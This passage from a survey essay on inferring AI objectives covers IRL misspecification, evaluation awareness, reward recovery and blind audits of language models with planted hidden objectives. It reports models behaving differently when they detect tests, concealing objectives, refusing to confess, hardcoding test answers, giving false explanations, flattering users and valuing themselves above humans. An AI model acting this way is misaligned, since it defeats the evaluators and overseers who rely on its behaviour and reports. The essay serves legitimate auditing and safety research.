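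Knowing how an agent reaches its decisions can also help us infer its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even better. She might want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She calls, which fits the first aim if she thinks she will probably win and the second if she thinks she will probably lose. Suppose we could read her decision procedure. If it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50 per cent, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50 per cent, she wants him to win. But this works only if we are right about what each part of the procedure represents, which we also have to infer.

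### Small errors in the assumed planner

Even an observer with a good idea of the planner will get some details wrong. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how much such errors matter for the three planners that IRL methods most often assume: the perfect optimiser, the noisy agent, and the agent in Bayesian IRL, which makes occasional mistakes but plans as if it will act perfectly afterwards.

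In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes perfect optimisation can tolerate essentially no error in that assumption. The planner from Bayesian IRL tolerates more. If the observer only needs to know the best policy, it is enough that the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the observer wants to know how the agent ranks all policies, both this planner and the noisy agent tolerate only a wrong estimate of how noisy the choices are, because that error just rescales the rewards.

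None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor, however small the error. Suppose the noisy agent in the two rooms has its usual discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. Setting v(A) = −200 and v(B) = 0 in the formula for the feasible set gives a reward function that fits the behaviour exactly under the observer's assumption. Under the real discount factor, most of the terms in v are potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy, but 0.01 × v(s′) is left over. This is a penalty of 2 each time the agent moves to A or stays there. Heading for A was worth 1.386 more than heading for B, so with the penalty it is worth 0.614 less, and the best policy under the inferred reward function is to go to B.

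The rewards in this example are extreme, from about −202 to 178. An observer who assumed that the reward depends only on the room would do much better, inferring a bonus of 1.558 for being in A when the true bonus is 1.540. The theorem describes what can happen when any reward function is allowed, but in practice the choice is usually limited.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also begin with a worst case. If actions vary continuously, like a steering angle, there is always a planner that is almost identical to the assumed one but makes the inferred reward badly wrong. However, this planner has to differ from the assumed one at exactly the actions in the record, which they consider unlikely in practice.

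For less contrived planners, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's real choices differ from those the assumed planner would make with the same reward. If the agent picks between two options 80% and 20% of the time and the assumed planner predicts 75% and 25%, D is 0.007. If it predicts 60% and 40%, D is 0.092. The number c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Improving the assumed planner therefore lowers the limit on the error in proportion to the reduction in D.

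The result requires a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in grid environments and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the planner did not lead to large errors in the reward, whether the biases were simulated or came from human players.

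The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that an observer using the right planner would infer a unique reward function. In the two rooms, the error of 0.01 had such a large effect because it multiplied a value function that the data did not constrain at all. A small mistake about the planner is therefore most dangerous when the observer has no good prior over rewards.

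Larger mistakes can mislead even in simple cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted agent on a grid that goes to a reward near the bottom because it can't see far enough to notice the one at the top. An observer who assumes the agent is noisy but far-sighted concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In tests on random environments and a driving task, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. A developer who knows the discount factor from training could make the same mistake, because a trained network may in effect look less far ahead than an agent with that discount factor would.

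### Whether there is a single objective to find

The pair with zero reward could be a fair description of some AI systems. A network might have thousands of habits, each triggered by a certain kind of situation, without accumulating any one thing across them. A reward function fitted to its behaviour would then summarize those habits, and it could fail as soon as a new situation triggered a different one.

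Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found more order in language models than unrelated habits would produce. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, so that the result was a probability. They then modelled the value of each outcome as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

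P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x 84 per cent of the time.

One test of whether a model's preferences are ordered is how often they form a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. More capable models also had more decisive preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of their values are troubling, such as valuing themselves above humans.

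The low rate of cycles shows that the answers aren't arbitrary, but any procedure that scores each outcome will avoid cycles, including a habit of choosing whichever description sounds kinder. The method also relies mainly on models' stated preferences. An observer who treats the answers as evidence of what a model will pursue when it acts has to assume that the same preferences govern its answers and its actions, which is an assumption about the planner.

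Some researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that capable agents must end up with a single consistent set of preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences might pay a little each time to swap z for y, y for x and x for z, ending up with what it started with but less money. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that such arguments are weaker than alignment researchers often presume. An agent can have no preference at all between some outcomes and still avoid these losses by following a suitable rule. Maximising expected utility can also take a lot of computation and bring only limited benefits. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee that more capable systems will have a single objective.

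Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure based on how well we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. A mouse in a maze scores highest if it always takes the uniquely best route to the cheese, and lowest if it moves at random.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. It is often unclear how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player who wins may have wanted just to win, or to win by a certain margin. Behaviour is also harder to interpret when other agents are present. A mouse that moves away from the cheese while another mouse is watching may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude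 that a goal-directedness score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

An observer can accept this and still compare models by their predictions. If one short reward function keeps predicting correctly in new environments while a list of habits must be revised repeatedly, the reward function is the better description. If every environment requires a different reward function, the observer should seriously consider that the system may have no single objective.

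*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate what a model can do from what it is willing to do. The researchers first estimated each model's capabilities, then checked whether it used them fully in a task that required several at once. Most of the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested were not fully goal-directed by this measure. Suppose a coding agent finds 90 per cent of faulty tests when that is its only job, but reports only 30 per cent of them while writing a program. Inability alone doesn't explain the gap, unless doing both at once is much harder. The method also assumes that the agent was trying its best when the researchers measured its capabilities.

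These results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, since a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still do little to bring about the ones it ranks highest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for combining several kinds of evidence. Its evidence comes from changing details of the agent's environment, setting tasks with more than one goal, and examining the agent's internal representations.

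### Behaviour that depends on signs of a test

A camera can affect what it records. If it carries a lamp, the highlights on a shiny object move when the camera does. But the laws of optics describe this effect, so an observer can correct for it. An AI system may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and no known law describes how the system's behaviour will change.

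In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks what good behaviour in tests can show about such a system. He writes its policy as π(a|h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is any information the system has that correlates with being tested. This could be an explicit announcement or just a style of question that is more common in tests. The system doesn't have to be certain it is being tested or want to mislead anyone. The test results would look the same whether its good behaviour depends on a familiar format or it pursues a different aim outside tests.

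His theorem assumes that the tests cover only a finite set of interactions, that the system's behaviour can depend on z, and that at least two possible sets of aims or rules lead to the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere. Each possible test record then has the same probability under both sets, so no analysis of the records can distinguish them, even if the system passes every test.

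Most of the conclusion follows from the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. Even without evaluation awareness, no finite set of tests covers every situation. With evaluation awareness, a test can also match a real situation in every respect that seems relevant and still not reveal what the system does there. This is because the system uses signs of testing to distinguish situations that look like the same state to the observer.

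Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails mark the safe path. In real use, half the layouts have no guardrails. One version of the agent always avoids the lava. A second version also tries to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated attempts in the test layouts, the first version failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In real use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.381 per cent. Running more tests with guardrails would never have revealed this difference.

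The signs of testing also limit how much behaviour can change. If I is the information that z carries about whether the system is in a test, and tests and real use are equally likely, Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest possible difference between tests and real use in the probability of any action or set of actions. If z lets the system guess correctly 55 per cent of the time, I is 0.005 (using natural logarithms) and V is at most 0.10. If it allows only a coin toss, I is zero and behaviour can't differ at all.

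This gives developers a reason to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible, but it is hard to know whether they have succeeded, because a capable system might be able to tell the two apart even when people can't. A limit of 10 percentage points is also too loose if the action is so harmful that even one case in 10,000 would be too many.

To show that a language model can have this kind of policy, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one to give one harmless label when its instructions contained a notice of evaluation and another when they contained a notice of real use. With the wording from training, it gave the right label every time, even for new requests. When he reworded the notices but kept their meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two thirds. The model had learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to the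 general idea of being tested.

He argues that because ordinary training produced this policy so easily, an observer can't rely on a simplicity bias to rule it out. But the training examples showed the model both behaviours and when to use each, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a policy arises without examples like these.

Current models also show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's safety report for its language model GPT-6.2 Astra, published with the model in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, so an observer also has to compare the model's behaviour when it shows these signs with its behaviour when it doesn't.

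A failed test is still informative because it shows something the system will do in at least one situation, but a pass is harder to interpret. Developers can compare test results with records of real use, and a large difference would be a warning. But those records consist mostly of ordinary requests. Developers build many tests because the situations they care about are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so there may be no records of real use to compare with those tests.

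## Tests on language models with a known objective

Researchers can test optical flow estimators on rendered scenes because they know the true motion. They have no such record of an ordinary language model's objective. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that when misalignment arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown. Researchers therefore make models whose objectives they know. Some train a model on a reward that they can compute for any text, then test whether they can reconstruct that reward from the model's outputs alone. Others plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it.

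### Reconstructing a reward from outputs

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid offensive language. The reward came from a classifier that scores how toxic a text is. To recover this reward, the researchers used a version of Ng and Russell's margin method. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic ones from the original model, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. The function was a weighted sum of the numbers the original model uses to represent a text. The recovered reward functions classified 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger.

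This was a favourable test, because the researchers had sorted the examples by the quality they hoped to find, which an auditor who doesn't know a model's objective can't do. The result for the larger model is also hard to interpret. Its original training had reduced the share of toxic continuations on a standard set of prompts only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, so its behaviour contained little evidence of the reward. Some of the accuracy may therefore have come from the choice of examples. But behaviour also mattered, because accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when the original training had gone badly.

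The method produced a new reward function after each of its 60 passes through the data. Eight of those for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some gave toxic text a large penalty while others gave non-toxic text a large bonus. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it is a problem for an auditor when avoiding toxicity conflicts with another aim. Suppose a model can give a helpful answer that contains an insult, and the helpfulness adds 5 to the reward. The model gives the answer if the penalty for toxicity is 2, but not if it is 20. An auditor couldn't tell which penalty is right by comparing texts that differ only in toxicity.

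### Better predictions from a less accurate reward

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, measured prediction and recovery separately. They again trained small models with a toxicity classifier, then generated 20,000 pairs of outputs for each model family, with one output from before training and one from after. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the inferred reward function gets wrong or scores almost equally.

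To compare an inferred reward with the true one, they subtracted the average from each set of scores, divided by the sum of the absolute deviations, and added up the differences that remained. The resulting distance is 0 if the two rewards differ only by a constant and a choice of units. For two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores, it would be about 1.41. These are the results for a model with 410 million parameters, using three versions of maximum entropy IRL:

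| Method | Prediction (F1 score, higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures the method finds by itself | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on failures found with true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

In Patel and colleagues' table, the version that predicted best was further from the true reward than the standard method, although they describe it as the most faithful of all. The version closest to the true reward used toxicity labels to find its mistakes, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have those labels.

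Patel and colleagues also prove that their method shrinks the feasible set, because it requires a larger reward margin for the preferred output in each failure. But the observer imposes this requirement rather than inferring it from the model's behaviour. As with Ng and Russell's rule, scaling up the rewards increases the margins, so unless the size of the rewards is limited, the requirement doesn't exclude any ranking of outputs.

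Every method recovered the reward less accurately when few pairs contrasted a toxic output with a non-toxic one. Comparing two harmless outputs gives little information about the penalty for toxicity, much as looking at a blank wall gives little information about motion.

An inferred reward can be useful without being accurate. When Patel and colleagues retrained a model on their inferred reward, the model produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward. This is a good result for someone who wants a less toxic model, but it doesn't show what else the reward would favour on other kinds of prompts.

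### A narrow posterior can hide the ambiguity

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over reward functions, as Bayesian IRL does. The reward of a text is θ·φ, where φ is a list of features taken from the model's internal representation of the text and θ is a list of weights. The prior gives every weight a mean of zero and the same variance. For a pair of texts, the probability that the trained model's output is the better one is

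1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ₁ − φ₂))),

where φ₁ belongs to the trained model's output, φ₂ to the original model's, and α is a fixed number.

The tests covered models with up to 8 billion parameters. The inferred reward picked out the trained model's output in 75 per cent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. When a program that scores helpfulness replaced the toxicity classifier, the figure was about 73 per cent for both sizes.

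Bou and colleagues also fed in the data in five rounds, using the result of each round as the prior for the next. This made the distribution far narrower than a single round did, with the logarithm of its volume (measured by the determinant of the covariance matrix) falling from −196 to −897. They interpret this as a large reduction in ambiguity, but accuracy on pairs was 76.0 per cent with one round and 75.2 per cent with five.

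Their calculation probably also understates the ambiguity, because it ignores correlations between weights. With sound tests, the coding agent's behaviour fixes only a + b = 1, where a is its weight on the user's wishes and b its weight on passing tests. Suppose the prior gives a and b a standard deviation of 1 each, and the data determine their sum to within 0.1. The correct posterior then has a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight, since a high a can go with a low b. The best approximation without correlations estimates each weight at 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. An agent that cares only about passing tests would be five standard deviations from this estimate, although it fits the data perfectly.

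The later rounds improved the reward in practice. A model retrained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models retrained on the rewards from later rounds produced coherent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

An auditor can also use the distribution to identify unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, a random affected output had a more uncertain reward than a random clean one 86 to 88 per cent of the time. The auditor can compute this uncertainty from a text's features without seeing which output the model would choose, but can't use it to detect differences that the features leave out.

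### Fitting a model of human politeness

Rewards built from hundreds of internal features are hard to interpret. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, start instead from three motives that psychologists have used to explain polite speech. A speaker wants to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as having a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The probability of each remark is proportional to

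exp(α·(w₁·information + w₂·kindness + w₃·presentation)),

and the researchers estimate the three weights from the remarks a model chooses.

In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that deserves a certain number of stars, and the model picks one of eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both, so the objective was known. When the instruction was to be informative, the fitted weight on information rose, as it should. On held-out answers, the fitted weights gave an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are an easy standard to beat.

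The instruction to make the listener feel good mainly raised the weight on presentation and lowered the weight on information. Taken literally, this means the models gave more weight to seeming kind than to being kind, and Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a signature of sycophancy. The test can't confirm this, because the researchers knew which instruction they had given but not the true weights. They propose applying the method to models trained to be sycophantic, which would be a stronger test. The method can only divide a model's behaviour among motives that someone has listed, and the researchers acknowledge that their three may not be the ones that best describe language models.

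Murthy and colleagues also tracked two open models, Qwen and Llama, through further training on different sets of human or synthetic feedback. The choice of starting model appeared to affect the final weights more than the choice of feedback did. A developer who knows only the last training signal may therefore miss much of what shaped a model's objective.

### Blind audits

An auditor usually doesn't know which motives to test for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a planted objective without being told what kind it was. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rewarded by the programs that grade such models, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated. The three that could study the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which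 could only send it prompts, did not. Because the successful teams had both the internals and the training data, the experiment doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Four teams are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the audit many times. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For instance, one version flatters every user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. An audit succeeded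 if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write the openings of many texts, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. It worked best on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, so part of its success may come from getting them to reproduce the kind of text that planted it. On the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

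Tools that examine or alter a model's internals helped with some models. One planted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. In one group of models, the investigator uncovered it in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features that people can label. With this tool, the investigator saw features related to AI governance, asked about them and succeeded in 8 of 16 audits. But the best prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

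Another planted behaviour resembles the coding agent's. When a problem was impossible, the model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers and presented them as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator still asked general questions about coding and puzzles, and did not reach the right hypothesis about what the model was doing.

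Even when investigators guess correctly in these audits, they have usually identified a behaviour rather than the objective behind it. A model might write the expected answers into its programs because it wants to pass tests, because it wants to please the user, or out of habit. These explanations predict different behaviour if the user asks for an honest failure report, but the benchmark doesn't require the investigator to choose between them.

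### Whether internals supply a second equation

A model's internals can act like the second brightness equation at a corner only if they contain information that its behaviour doesn't reveal and the observer knows how to read them.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internals add information beyond what its behaviour provides. The researchers trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case had ten fields, and a rule used between one and four of them. For example, a rule for deciding whether to violate a safety policy might use only the level of oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk. An AI investigator saw a model's decisions in ten cases, with or without a readout of the model's internals for those cases, and had to predict the model's decisions in new cases.

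Some of the models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measure how much a small change in each field would affect the decision. Other tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their readouts mostly reflected which fields were present and what they contained, not which ones the model used.

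Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such readout can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

I is the information the readout carries about the model's decision beyond what the investigator already has from the ten cases, the model's explanation and the new case. If I is zero, the readout adds nothing, just as a second edge parallel to the first adds nothing about an object's motion. A gain of 5 percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005 nats.

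The formula describes an ideal investigator, who can ignore a useless tool and so never does worse with it, but Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator did worse with some tools. When one tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

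Reading a model's internals also requires assumptions about how training stores a behaviour there. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with tools including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

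The oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when the researchers had worked it into the data for one stage of the model's ordinary training, and 16.3 per cent when the model had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. Detection rates can therefore differ greatly between models that behave almost identically. An auditor who finds nothing has to judge whether the model has no quirk or whether training has stored one in a form that the tool can't detect.

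The best readings generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of a reference model, such as the version from before the quirk was added. This removes most of what the two models share, but it would also remove any objective the earlier version already had. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model.

A model's internals can thus provide a second equation, but its coefficients are uncertain. Tools that measure what affects a decision come closest to providing this equation, because they test a link between a feature and an action. But they only show which features matter in the cases examined, so the auditor still has to infer what the model would do in other cases.

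### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor another kind of evidence. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined how much this evidence helps. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model to have one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The training rewarded only the biased answers and neither rewarded nor penalized the reasoning. An AI auditor then tried to identify the bias in 163 of these models.

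Without internal tools, the auditor was more successful on models whose written reasoning explicitly used the bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Some of this correlation may reflect differences between the three biases, since the auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Internal tools helped with the racial bias, but one of them made the results worse for the age bias.

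Written reasoning is therefore most useful when it includes what drives the model's answer, but an auditor can't assume that it does. Zhong and colleagues easily trained models to follow one rule while confidently citing another. An auditor can check an explanation by changing the feature it mentions and seeing whether the answer changes, but this is again evidence from behaviour in a new situation.

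### Whether planted objectives resemble ordinary ones

Optical flow networks can be trained on synthetic scenes, where the true motion is known. In principle, an auditing program could likewise be trained on models with planted objectives to learn which readings go with which objectives. This would work only if objectives that arise in ordinary training produce similar readings.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because short training on a single behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network. Szablewski and colleagues' results support this concern, since the quirks they mixed into ordinary training were often among the hardest to detect. But they used small models and harmless quirks, so the effect could differ in size for a serious objective in a larger model.

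Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models and found that the narrow training had made ordinary conversation worse and the written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. They then retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens, one of the internal tools that had failed in the original study, tended to improve most where general ability recovered most. Some of the poor results for internal tools may therefore come from damage to the test models.

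Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by averaging the trained network's weights with the original ones. In one case, they kept 80 per cent of the change, and the model still gave the biased answer about three quarters of the time, as it had before. But resemblance to the original model is only a rough measure of realism, and closer resemblance didn't consistently make biases easier or harder to detect. The racial bias was easier to detect in the internals of models that kept more of their medical accuracy, while the gender bias was harder to detect in models that kept more of their conversational quality.

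A prior also has to include how common each objective is, which tests with planted objectives can't measure because researchers choose the objectives. All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none. Suppose an audit detects 58 per cent of hidden objectives and wrongly reports a hidden objective in 5 per cent of models without one. About 1 report in 10 is correct if 1 model in 100 has a hidden objective, compared with about 3 in 4 if 1 model in 5 has one.

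Nobody can label the objective of an ordinary language model the way annotators could label the true motion in real video. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing auditing tools on models made by many training methods, since it isn't known which method best represents future frontier models. A tool that works on all of these models deserves more trust than one that works on a single kind, though ordinary training could still produce objectives unlike any that researchers have planted.
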